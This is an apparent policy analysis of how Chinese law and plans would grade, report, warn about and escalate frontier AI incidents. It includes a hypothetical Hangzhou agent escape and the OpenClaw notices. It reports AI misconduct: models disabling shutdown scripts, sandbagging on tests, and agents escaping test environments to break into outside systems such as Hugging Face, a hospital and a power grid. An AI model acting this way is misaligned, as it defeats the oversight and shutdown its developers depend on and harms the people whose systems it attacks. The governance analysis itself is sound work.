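According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 edition of the framework introduced principles for grading AI risks. The 2026 edition grades risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use, and matches safety measures to the grade. A model that helps run a power grid should therefore need stricter safeguards than the same model in a homework app.

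A risk grade applies to a system before anything has gone wrong, while an incident grade applies to an event. A high-risk system can have a trivial fault, and a widely used app with a low risk grade could have a serious leak. When an incident begins, officials can use the risk grade to decide where to look first, but not to determine which government should take command.

The framework's language on emergencies echoes Xi's April 2025 remarks. Principle 1.5 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. TC260 presents this system as still to be built. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) adds that companies should improve their emergency procedures to detect, locate and deal with problems.

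The framework's examples of danger are much closer to a frontier AI incident than those in the 2025 guide. TC260 cites industry reports that some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and that others deliberately underperformed when they detected that they were being tested. In some cases, models trying to improve their test scores broke out of the test environment and into real computer systems. TC260 says that attacks by AI agents could, at worst, cause widespread cyber incidents without warning.

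A break-in to another organization's computer systems is clearly a cyber incident, so officials could grade it under the existing rules. Those rules don't obviously cover a model that hides its abilities or refuses to shut down in a laboratory but causes no damage.

### Whether an AI law or emergency plan is coming

The central authorities do not appear to have published a national emergency plan for AI. An unpublished one may exist, since a department can adopt a plan for its own field at an internal meeting.

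China has moved slowly toward an AI law. In March 2025, the National People's Congress Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the year's legislative plans showed no rush to pass a law. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentioned AI but created no new duties for developers.

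Interest in AI legislation had grown by the fall of 2026. Chen Yixin called for faster progress on it in September, and in October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on draft AI laws written by experts. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that in November officials described planned legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards that would apply from development to deployment. They gave no timetable. Standards that start at the development stage could cover unreleased models, which the 2025 guide does not cover.

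### A dangerous capability with no victims

Suppose a company tests a model before release and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody outside the company has used the model. The table applies the three measures in TC260's guide to this discovery and, for comparison, to a leak of medical conversations from a popular chatbot.

| Measure | Leak of medical conversations | Pathogen capability found in testing |
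|---|---|---|
| Importance of the services or data | High | No public service affected |
| Business loss | Compensation and lost customers | None so far |
| Harm to society | Serious and visible | None so far |
| Likely level | Major | Lowest level, or not an incident |

The leak is serious, but the capability could lead to far more deaths. The guide's measures wrongly rank the leak higher because they are based on damage that has already happened.

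The Emergency Response Law is more flexible, because it covers events that "may cause" serious harm and requires people to report abnormal signs. The company could therefore have to report such signs before any harm has occurred.

A company lawyer could reply that the law defines an emergency as something that happens suddenly, whereas a model acquires its abilities gradually during training. The lawyer could add that a cracked dam is failing, while a capable model may be working as its makers intended, and that companies would flood the authorities with reports if every worrying test result counted as an emergency. These are reasonable objections to reporting every result, but they don't justify withholding the worst ones, and no official threshold defines which those are.

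Zhang and colleagues report that CAICT tested 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own risk monitoring platform. Neither finding corresponds to any of the four incident grades.

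If AI had a measure like earthquake magnitude, officials could grade a danger before they could count the damage. Zhang and colleagues propose dangerous capability thresholds, which could serve this purpose. Developers would decide in advance what to test for, which results would trigger a stronger response, and what precautions to take in response. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory for frontier developers.

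China already has a voluntary example of AI risk thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names specific tests for it. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. The European Union's code of practice similarly asks companies to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that no current model has reached.

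Capability tests are less reliable than seismometers. TC260's examples include models that deliberately underperformed, so a low score may understate what a model can do. The developer also usually runs the test, so it has much the same conflict of interest as a county that counts its own accident deaths. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results.

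Independent testing would help with the conflict of interest. A researcher at a state institute told 央广网 that China was combining companies' own assessments with checks by third parties and regulators. But an official from the CAC's technical center said in the same report that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was still lacking.

A threshold would also have to account for who can access the model. The same capability is more urgent in a model that anyone can download than in one kept on a secured server, because users may remove the open model's safety mechanisms and the developer cannot recall every copy. Theft of a model's files may cause little immediate business loss, but it could matter more than a data leak if the model can run cyberattacks. A useful grade would combine what the model can do, who has access to it, and how quickly the developer could shut it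 down.

Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue that existing research neglects the future effects of AI accidents. Weng calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup safeguards, but an article by one doctoral student at the Central Party School is weak evidence of official policy. TC260 has made the grading of AI application security a drafting priority for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. However, a standard for applications might again not cover a model that nobody has deployed.

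Foreign policy may force China to settle sooner how AI incidents are reported and classified. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a communication channel for "SI" (superintelligence) incidents, Lee writes. They were still setting up the hotline in November, according to AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before Beijing can use the hotline for a dangerous test result, a company has to report the result and an official has to decide that it counts as an incident.

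## Who may warn the public about an AI incident

After an official decides that a dangerous test result counts as an incident, someone must still decide whether to warn the public. China has no separate rule for AI warnings, so who may issue one depends on the kind of harm. An outbreak caused by an AI-designed pathogen would fall under the rules for infectious diseases. AI voice fraud would get no public alert because it is a crime. An AI system's attack on computers would be a cyber incident, which has its own color-coded warnings.

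### Who issues each color

The colors come from the national cyber incident plan. The Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs released it on June 27, 2017, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). The office is a Party body that shares its staff with the CAC. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware had infected more than 30,000 Chinese organizations, NDTV reported.

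The plan allows provinces and central departments to issue orange, yellow and blue warnings for their own territory or sector. Only the national cyber emergency office, part of the CAC, can issue a red one. Provinces share their warning power with the cities and counties below them. The trial plan for Cangxi county in Sichuan, *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2023), sets out the division there.

| Warning level | Incident that has happened or may happen | Who issues it in Sichuan |
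|---|---|---|
| Red | Especially major | National cyber emergency office |
| Orange | Major | Province's cyber emergency office |
| Yellow | Significant | City's cyber emergency office |
| Blue | Ordinary | County's office, or the city's if several counties, departments or industries are involved |

The national office also issues any warning that involves several provinces, departments or industries, whatever its color. This exception would probably cover most warnings about AI. A popular chatbot has users in every province, so the CAC would decide whether to issue even a yellow warning about it. A province could issue its own warning if an AI agent attacked one local hospital network, but not if the same agent was running on computers all over the country.

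MIIT has its own plan for the public internet, published in November 2017, according to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*. Under that plan, the ministry can issue an orange warning itself but must ask the national office to issue a red one. Its provincial branches can issue yellow and blue warnings.

The cyber plans, including Shanghai Municipality's 2019 plan and Cangxi's, tie each warning color to an incident grade, which the general law does not do. So if officials cannot tell whether a model's dangerous ability would lead to a "major" or a "significant" incident, they also cannot tell whether the warning should be orange or yellow, or which office should issue it.

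### Warnings meant mainly for officials

A cyber warning may not reach the public even when someone issues it. After a red warning, Cangxi's cyber office must staff its phones around the clock, and its technical team must prepare a response and check its vehicles, equipment and software. The county plan contains no instructions for residents. That omission makes sense for an attack on government servers, which residents can do little about, but not for a faulty AI agent on their own laptops.

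Under the Cybersecurity Law, when a cyber risk grows, government departments at the provincial level and above are to warn the public and publish ways to reduce the harm. The CAC coordinates the release of monitoring and warning information, according to CTILS's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. A county's blue warning therefore looks more like an internal alert than a public warning.

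The rules are even stricter during a serious incident. In the top two levels of response, Cangxi's propaganda department handles the news under the guidance of the city's propaganda department, and no other department may release information without approval. An engineer in the county's cyber office who knew which program residents should uninstall would need permission to tell them.

Cangxi also leaves "information content" incidents, such as the spread of illegal material online, to a separate plan. If an AI model flooded social media with false reports of a bank's collapse, officials could not simply rely on the cyber plan's color-coded warning levels.

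### Whether the 2017 plan is still in force

The CAC does not appear to have published a successor to the 2017 plan. Cangxi cited that plan in 2023, as did the *宝清县网络安全事件应急预案* (September 2023) from Baoqing county in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang. Lawmakers have since revised the Emergency Response Law and the Cybersecurity Law. The amended Cybersecurity Law still has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the contents list in CSET's translation.

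The central government is revising its emergency plans, so a new version may come soon. Until it does, the 2017 rules, which predate AI agents by years, are the best guide to who can issue a warning.

### Who has actually warned about AI

In early 2026, Chinese authorities issued a series of notices about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. The dates and contents below come from Concordia AI. The August notice is the Ministry of State Security's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), which it published on WeChat. OpenClaw became popular at the start of the year, so the delays for the first three notices are upper limits.

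| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Main danger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | MIIT's vulnerability database | "Relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw | Up to 5 weeks |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins, misread commands | Up to 11 weeks |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Use of OpenClaw to spread misinformation | Up to 12 weeks |
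| August 5 | Ministry of State Security | AI models that act on their own | 5 days to 5 weeks |

The February notice came closest to a formal warning. Concordia AI calls it an "early warning", and MIIT has the power to issue color-coded warnings. But Concordia AI mentions no color or grade, so the notice was more likely advice. MIIT's plan for the public internet lets the ministry publish such advice as "risk tips" (风险提示) about dangers below the warning level.

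CNCERT's notice was probably also advice, because CNCERT is a technical team and the 2017 plan assigns color-coded warnings to the emergency offices. CNCERT later wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. The Ministry of State Security called its own guidance a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after users' nickname for the agent.

These notices had no legal force, but they reached many people. A *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning was forwarded more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and posts about the lobster manual got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. A colored warning would have obliged officials to act, but it might not have reached more users.

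The August notice followed a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The notice is clearly advice, since the ministry left out the color, grade and deadline that a formal cyber warning would normally include. State television's version (央视新闻, 2026) also calls it a "safety tip" (安全提示).

The ministry told people not to enter identity or bank card numbers into AI apps, to give AI tools as few permissions as possible, and to be wary of foreign AI tools of unknown origin. It told government and research staff to keep secret files away from online AI tools. Limiting permissions could contain a misbehaving agent on a user's own device, but most of the other advice would not protect against the danger the ministry had just described, in which a model finds an unknown flaw and breaks into a company's servers.

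On September 1, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave a broader public warning at a press conference reported in 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*. She said that recent incidents called for high vigilance about an extreme loss of control over AI, and that attackers could turn agents like OpenClaw into tools for spying or breaking into networks. Her bureau does the daily work of the national cyber emergency office, so it would handle a red warning. But she only assessed the risk and did not tell anyone to do anything.

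Chinese authorities can therefore talk about AI dangers quickly and openly without using the formal system. But OpenClaw is an open-source program from outside China, and the July incident happened at an American company, so neither case would have embarrassed a Chinese developer or the local officials who supported it. The notices are weak evidence of how soon the same authorities would warn people about a Chinese model.

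### What developers and researchers may publish

OpenAI was also an example of a developer speaking first. According to the CAC's magazine *中国网信*, it announced in August 2026 that it was slowing some work on its Astra model, which might have reached the "critical" threshold in an internal safety assessment. A Chinese developer that wanted to make a similar announcement would have to work out which disclosure rules applied.

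The most specific rules are the 2021 provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products, from the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), still includes them in the current framework. Under Article 7, the company that provides a product must report a flaw to MIIT's information-sharing platform within two days, as the law firm 汉坤 (2026) notes. The article does not require the company to tell MIIT first, and the company must also tell users if they need to install a fix.

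Article 9 restricts what anyone may publish about a flaw:

- Nobody may publish it before the provider has a fix, unless MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security have assessed the case for early release.
- Nobody may deliberately exaggerate the danger or publish tools for exploiting the flaw.
- Nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals, except the product's provider.

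A way to make an AI agent leak its user's passwords would probably count as a vulnerability, but a chatbot's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify as one. On a narrow reading, the 2021 rules neither require the developer to report that ability nor stop the developer from disclosing it publicly. A cautious company would probably still ask its regulator before doing so.

The CAC had proposed wider controls in November 2019, in draft measures on publishing information about cyber threats. The security company 安天 (2019), or Antiy, reprinted the draft with a commentary. The draft would have barred companies, organizations and individuals from putting the word "warning" (预警) in a title without government approval. Anyone publishing news of a break-in would first have had to report it to the police at city level or above. Anyone publishing a nationwide analysis of cyber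 risks would first have had to report to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.

The CAC does not appear to have finalized the draft, so its rules are not binding. They still show how officials wanted to divide the work. Antiy (安天) explained that companies could still publish risk notices, but that a formal "warning" was a serious administrative act of the state.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

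The best-known case under the vulnerability rules began on November 24, 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Log4j is a free component that records events in a huge number of programs, and the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public on December 9, and MIIT heard about it that day from another organization, 15 days after Apache did.

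That December, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform, saying the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud responded that it had not realized at first how serious the flaw was.

The suspension was mild compared with a fine or the loss of a license, and its legal basis was debatable. The two-day reporting duty covers flaws in a company's own products, and Log4j was Apache's, though MIIT could argue that Alibaba Cloud used it in its own services. The company got into trouble for not reporting the flaw to the ministry. Telling Apache was normal practice among security researchers, and the rules allow it even when the provider is foreign.

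A developer that finds a serious flaw in a widely used AI component would now have good reason to tell MIIT within two days, even if it doubted the rule applied. Officials would then learn of the flaw sooner, but the ministry would still decide whether to issue its own notice.

### Whether the center should control warnings

One argument for central control is that false alarms cause panic and waste money. Security companies have a motive to exaggerate threats because they sell protection. The Chinese security company Antiy (安天) recalls that in 1992 an American company predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on more than 5 million computers on March 6, but the virus had infected only about 10,000.

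The 2021 rules already ban exaggeration, which deals with most of this problem. Reserving the colors for the government also makes sense, because it helps people tell an official alert from an advertisement. But neither measure prevents a developer from accurately describing a danger to the public.

Central control may also keep information away from attackers. 安天 points out that some severe flaws are so simple that a hint is enough for others to find them. Some old systems in critical infrastructure can only be fixed by replacing them, so publicizing their flaws widely could leave them exposed for years. Similarly, if a public warning named a model that can help make a pathogen, would-be attackers would learn which model to use, while most residents could do nothing with the information.

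Secrecy helps only if someone fixes the problem before attackers find it. Wang said that frontier models had become much better at finding flaws, which undermines defenses built around patching. If so, each week of silence gives less protection than it used to. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot repair every copy, so waiting for a fix may achieve little. The argument for secrecy is stronger for technical details than for the existence of a danger.

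The main objection to central control is delay. Antiy (安天) acknowledged that researchers and security companies feared the 2019 draft would make warnings slower and less complete. According to the Ministry of State Security, the OpenAI model carried out tens of thousands of automated operations during its attack without human instructions. A day-long approval process could be too slow for such an incident.

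Officials can publish advice without issuing a color-coded warning, as MIIT did in its February notice on OpenClaw, when many people were still trying the agent for the first time. But officials could study OpenClaw's dangers in its public code. With an unreleased model, they would depend on the developer for the facts and would probably need time to check its account before repeating it.

The people who know most about an incident may also stay silent. 安天 noted the concern that strict limits would discourage security research. A developer's engineers will usually understand a model's failure before any official does, and the general law gives them little protection if they post about it. They can report it to the authorities instead, but the authorities may not warn the public promptly. Health officials in Beijing had such reports in January 2020 and kept their preparations secret for six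 days.

The infectious diseases law now handles this better, letting disease control centers publish risk tips while governments issue the formal warnings. A similar rule for AI could let a technical body describe a danger at once and leave the color-coded warnings to the CAC. CNCERT did roughly this for OpenClaw. But CNCERT works under the CAC, and no published rule protects its freedom to name a Chinese developer's model if the CAC wants to wait.

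## How a frontier AI incident would be escalated, step by step

The CAC has to learn of an AI incident before it can decide whether to issue a warning. Companies have had binding deadlines for reporting cyber incidents since November 1, 2025, when the CAC's reporting measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) took effect. The measures do not mention AI, but they apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which clearly includes an AI developer with servers in Hangzhou. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that foreign companies doing any of these things are also covered.

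### Deadlines for reporting a cyber incident

A company that learns of an incident must check it against an official grading guide and report anything graded significant (较大) or worse. English versions of the rules vary confusingly in how they translate this grade. It is "relatively large" in Morgan Lewis' summary and "major" in CBL Translations' full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

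The guide has numerical thresholds, which the 2017 national plan mostly lacked. According to Morgan Lewis, a company must report if critical infrastructure is down for more than 10 minutes, if over 100,000 people lose power or medical care, or if the personal information of more than 1 million people is affected. The top grade has much higher thresholds, which Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists as disruption of utilities for over 10 million people, effects on more than half of a province's population, and a leak of 100 million people's data.

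The deadline depends on who runs the network.

| Who runs the network | First report | Onward report | Longest lawful delay before the national CAC knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the sector's regulator and the police | 30 minutes, to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, if major or worse | 1.5 hours |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the CAC, if major or worse | 3 hours |
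| Everyone else | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | 1 hour, to the CAC | 5 hours |

For critical infrastructure, CBL Translations names "the cybersecurity agency" as the first recipient. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* names the "protection department", meaning the regulator that oversees such infrastructure in its own sector. China Briefing's reading makes more sense because the recipient must then report to the national CAC. The last row, which Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* also describes, would cover most AI companies.

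If the company cannot yet assess the cause or likely course of the incident, its first report can cover only the systems involved, the time and place, the type of incident, the damage and the steps taken so far. The company must report the rest within 24 hours and submit a full analysis within 30 days of the end of the incident. Companies must also require their outside security and maintenance firms, by contract, to tell them about incidents.

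Other laws set the size of fines under the measures. If a late, false or incomplete report causes serious harm, the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. Officials who fail to pass a report on are also accountable. A company that took proper precautions, reported on time and limited the damage may get a lighter penalty or none (see also DLA Piper, 2025), but this leniency is discretionary, and the company must report before it knows whether it will benefit. The Emergency Response Law offers companies no such leniency for reporting honestly.

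### Response levels and who approves them

The national cyber incident plan has four response levels. At the highest, the authorities set up an emergency headquarters and monitor the situation around the clock, Xinhua reported when the plan came out in 2017. The city of Guangyuan, in Sichuan, adapted the system in a 2022 trial plan with three levels.

| City response | Incident grade | Who decides |
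|---|---|---|
| Level I | Especially major | The province's cyber emergency office starts it; the city's Party cyberspace commission approves a city headquarters |
| Level II | Major | The city's cyber emergency office proposes it; the commission approves |
| Level III | Significant or ordinary, but widespread, very harmful or easy to mishandle | The city's office proposes it; the commission agrees |

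Counties and departments handle other significant and ordinary incidents themselves. They must report these incidents to the city's office within three hours, but must report major incidents immediately. An official who is unsure of an incident's grade therefore has up to three more hours to report it if they choose the lower grade.

Under Guangyuan's plan, a Party commission approves the start of a response, whereas the general law gives that power to the government. The general law also puts the head of the government in the local headquarters, but Guangyuan's commander is the city leader responsible for cyber affairs. In Shanghai Municipality's plan, leaders of the city's cyberspace commission choose the commander. A specialized commander may understand the problem better than a mayor, but may have less authority over hospitals and power companies. Guangyuan's plan sets no deadline for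 the commission's approval, which could delay a response at a weekend.

Judging from the local plans, the national level probably works in a similar way. If so, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, would approve the highest level of response to a cyber incident.

### A Saturday night in Hangzhou

Suppose that at 22:00 on a Saturday, an engineer at an AI developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, finds that an AI agent has left its test environment. The agent is now running on rented servers and disrupting a hospital's network in Anhui province and a power company's systems in Jiangxi, where 300,000 people have lost electricity. Staff at the hospital and the power company notice the faults at the same time but do not know the cause. This case is hypothetical, but American developers disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from their test environments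 and broken into outside systems.

The table gives the latest lawful time for each step, assuming the power company counts as critical infrastructure and the hospital does not.

| Latest time | Step | Basis | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Developer reports to the district government | Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law; inferred that it applies | Company managers |
| At once | District reports to Hangzhou, and Hangzhou to Zhejiang | Articles 17 and 61 | District and city leaders |
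| 23:00 | Power company reports to its regulator and the police | Reporting measures, 1 hour | Power company managers |
| 23:30 | Regulator reports to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | Reporting measures, 30 minutes, if major or worse | The regulator, by choosing a lower grade |
| 02:00 | Developer reports to the Zhejiang CAC, hospital to the Anhui CAC | Reporting measures, 4 hours; inferred for the developer | Company lawyers, hospital managers |
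| 03:00 | Provincial offices report to the national CAC | Reporting measures, 1 hour | Provincial cyberspace officials |
| None set | CAC informs the Party center and the State Council | Inferred from the CAC's role in the Overall Plan | CAC leaders |
| None set | Central leaders decide whether to use or create a national headquarters | Overall Plan | Central leaders |

Under these rules, Beijing could learn of the blackout three and a half hours before it hears from the only people who know the cause. The power company could report an attack on its systems, but it would not know that the attacker is an AI agent or how to shut it down.

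### What the company has to decide

The developer's most urgent job is to stop the agent, and Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law would require this along with the report to the district. However, the article covers organizations where an accident happens, and the developer could argue that this accident is happening in Anhui and Jiangxi. It could make a similar argument under the reporting measures, because its own network may be working perfectly. In its questions and answers on the measures, the CAC says operators must report when an incident occurs, and defines an incident as harm to networks, systems or data.

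This argument is weak because the measures require an operator to assess and report an incident after "becoming aware" of it, in CBL's translation, and do not say that the damage must be on the operator's own network. The incident also began on the company's systems. Still, a lawyer could use the uncertainty to justify waiting until morning to report it.

The company can report the incident before it knows how the agent got out and give the cause in a later report, though managers may want to investigate before they tell anyone. The CAC also has a hotline, 12387, so an engineer could reach the authorities within minutes. The measures encourage individuals to report incidents but don't protect an employee who calls without the company's permission.

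Stopping the agent may also destroy evidence. If the engineer wipes the rented servers, investigators may never learn how the agent escaped. Guangyuan's plan requires local authorities to preserve evidence while they contain an incident, but it doesn't cover cases where they cannot do both. Because a hospital is offline, the company should disconnect the servers first, then save what evidence it can. Article 101 of the general law, which refers to the ordinary rules on necessity, might protect the engineer if disconnecting the servers also cuts off the cloud provider's other customers.

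### The local government and the Zhejiang CAC

The district government must pass the company's report to Hangzhou immediately. It may also report directly to the province, but officials have the usual reasons not to, and an AI company can be a source of local pride and tax revenue. They would probably call the company first and accept its claim that the problem was under control, which they would have few ways to check on a Saturday night.

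The Zhejiang CAC has a better idea of what to ask but sees no sign of damage in its own province. It can report separately to the national CAC, so a cautious mayor alone cannot block the news. It can also ask the company for logs and a technical explanation. Article 83 of the general law supports this by letting governments and their departments demand information they need for an emergency response, though they must keep it confidential.

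The Zhejiang government could use its Article 73 powers to order the agent shut down. Anhui's government can help the hospital restore its records but has no obvious authority over a company in Hangzhou. The servers may be in a third province. Territorial responsibility works well for a flood, but it is harder to apply when the damage, the developer and the servers are in different places.

### The police and the industry ministry

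The power company should notify the police by 23:00. The developer must also report a suspected crime to the police immediately, but it may not suspect one if no person ordered the attack. In that case, police in Jiangxi might spend the first hours looking for a hacker. Under the 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, the Ministry of Public Security supervises the protection of such systems, and the CAC coordinates that work.

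The police had a system for protecting networks about a decade before the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) describes the overlap between the two as a core tension in Chinese cybersecurity regulation. During the incident, the police might want to seize the servers as evidence while the CAC wanted the developer to keep working on them. This scenario is a guess, but the rules do not settle such a conflict in advance.

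MIIT could become involved in several ways. If the agent has reached the power company's industrial control systems, MIIT's 2017 guide to industrial control system incidents may apply. Under the guide, companies and local industry offices report developments to the ministry, which can send a team to direct the work on site. If the agent has stolen industrial data, the ministry also has a data security incident plan, which puts its internal leading group in charge within a national coordination mechanism. CMS describes another arrangement for the public internet, with an emergency office under both the CAC and MIIT.

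MIIT could probably help most by getting telecom and cloud companies to cut the agent off, although this too is an inference. The ministry's plans each cover a different problem, and the agent may cause all of these problems at once. The ministry could lose time deciding which plan to use, particularly if different offices are responsible for them.

### The CAC, the State Council and the Party leadership

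By 23:30 the national CAC may have a report of an attack on a power company. The hospital's and the developer's reports may arrive as late as 03:00. Someone then has to notice that all three are about the same event. Until then, the power regulator is handling a blackout and the health authorities are handling a computer failure, without knowing that a developer in Hangzhou may be able to end both.

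The regulator can delay even the first of these reports through its choice of grade. The blackout affects 300,000 people, which is well over the threshold for a significant incident but far below the 10 million needed for the top grade. If the regulator grades it as only significant, the 30-minute deadline does not apply. Guangyuan's wording would support a higher grade, because it counts the partial paralysis or long interruption of an important system as major. The incident could also become major later if the agent is still moving between networks, and under the Overall Plan that possibility is enough to require an immediate report.

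Once the CAC understands what has happened, command would go to the State Council under Article 18 of the general law, because the incident involves three provinces. A joint response, which the Overall Plan also allows, would be a poor choice because Anhui and Jiangxi would depend on Zhejiang to control the company and might have to negotiate with Zhejiang while the agent was still running.

The CAC would most likely coordinate a national response and send the main decisions to central leaders. The 2017 plan provides for a cyber headquarters at the highest response level, and using that existing headquarters would avoid the need to get a new one approved. The damage figures so far would not justify that level on their own, so someone would have to argue that an uncontrolled agent is more dangerous than they suggest. The Overall Plan's instruction to respond decisively to improbable, high-risk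 events supports that argument.

Central leaders could also act before the incident is graded, as Xi did on the day of the Guangxi plane crash. Xi knew that day how many people had been on board, but in this case his advisers and the developer may not know whether the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The CAC might therefore wait for its technical staff to confirm the company's account before it informs central leaders. Officials could defend this delay more easily than a cover-up, and a deadline would be less likely to prevent it.

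If everyone acts quickly, the developer's call to the hotline could put the CAC in touch with the developer's engineers before 22:30. The developer's account would not reach the CAC until 03:00 if everyone took the full time the measures allow. The rules require much faster reporting than those that governed the first reports from Wuhan, but five hours is still a long time when a program can carry out thousands of operations without a pause.

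### The same model, but only a test result

In a variant of this scenario, the agent stays inside its test environment, where it breaks into simulated copies of a hospital network and a power company. No real system is damaged, but the engineer still believes the agent could do the same outside the test environment.

The reporting measures no longer apply, because their definition of an incident requires harm. Companies therefore have no four-hour deadline to report and no promise of leniency if they do. Any duty to tell the authorities has to come from the Emergency Response Law, which covers events that have not happened yet.

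| Article | Who has a duty | What triggers it | Would it require a report here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Every organization | A possible emergency within the organization | Perhaps, but only "according to the rules", and AI has no specific ones |
| 60 | Anyone | Abnormal signs that an emergency may occur | Probably, if the danger is serious and the company cannot be sure of containing it |
| 62 | Local governments | Their own judgment that a major or especially major emergency may occur | Not from the company; the government must report upward once it reaches that judgment |

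Article 35 requires organizations to identify sources of danger, remove hazards and promptly report possible emergencies and the precautions they have taken. But the duty to report applies "according to the rules" (按照规定), and no binding rule specifies when an AI developer must report a test result to the government. Developers have only TC260's voluntary guidance, whereas chemical plant operators can look up what they must report to their regulator.

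Article 60 has no such qualification on the duty to report abnormal signs, but the word "abnormal" (异常) is open to dispute. A company that set out to test the agent's hacking skills can argue that finding them was expected and therefore not abnormal.

This defense is more convincing for some test results than for others. If an agent solves a hacking exercise its developers gave it, the result may be alarming without being abnormal. An agent that tries to leave the test environment without being asked is behaving abnormally on almost any reading, even if it fails. Article 60 should therefore cover an attempted escape more clearly than a high score. That leaves a gap, because a model with a very high score and no sign of misbehavior could still be dangerous if stolen.

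Article 62 applies once officials know about the result. If they conclude, with experts' help if necessary, that it could lead to a major emergency, they must alert the government above them and other areas at risk. If an agent can attack hospitals anywhere in the country, any area could be at risk. A district that took the article literally would have to warn governments across China, so it would probably ask the province what to do instead.

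Article 33, which requires governments to register and inspect sources of danger, might offer a more orderly way to handle such a model. Counties, cities and provinces all have this duty for dangers that could cause major emergencies. Officials could in principle treat a frontier model as a source of danger and order safeguards before anything went wrong, although the drafters were presumably thinking of dams and chemical stores. Article 33 also requires governments to publish the dangers they register, which may make officials reluctant to list a model that criminals would want to steal.

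On the best reading, the engineer's company should report the test result under Article 60. But it could probably stay silent without breaking any rule a regulator could easily enforce. The law sets no fine for failing to report and names no professional body to receive reports about AI. The company might still report to stay on good terms with the CAC.

### Who would tell other governments

Suppose that at 01:00 on the night of the real escape, the developer finds the agent on a server in Singapore. The company can presumably ask the server's owner to switch it off, but it is not allowed to explain freely how the agent got in. If the agent used an unknown flaw in another company's product, China's vulnerability rules would let the developer tell the product's maker but not Singapore's cybersecurity agency.

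Formal notice abroad would have to come from the central government. Under Article 14 of the Emergency Response Law, China cooperates with foreign governments and international organizations on monitoring, warning and response, but is not required to notify them. Article 104 covers the opposite situation, an emergency abroad that threatens Chinese citizens or property, and puts the foreign ministry in charge, together with other departments. The 2017 cyber plan comes closer to requiring notice because, according to NDTV, it requires the relevant departments to open international channels of communication when a sudden international threat arises.

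None of these rules specifies which office would contact Singapore. The foreign ministry would be the natural choice for a formal message, and CNCERT for technical details. Both would probably want approval from the CAC or central leaders first. Other governments might well learn of the escape from a company under attack in their own country before China notified them.

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for superintelligence incidents. Once it is running, it could shorten this process for one foreign government. The two countries do not appear to have published a list of events that would require a call, a deadline for making one, or the name of the office that would answer. Before calling, an official in Beijing would still have to judge whether a blackout that an agent caused in part of Jiangxi was a superintelligence incident or an ordinary cyber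 incident with an unusual cause.

The "red lines" proposed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, like the risk tiers in the European Union's code of practice, are thresholds at which developers should strengthen a model's safeguards. A government could also use the red lines as criteria for deciding when to inform others. It would still have to decide how much to reveal, because telling others that a Chinese model has crossed a red line on biological weapons would also show a rival what that model can do.

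Public health has a more developed test. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Applied loosely to AI, this test would have required China to report the Hangzhou escape even if the agent had never left the country, because the event was both serious and unusual.

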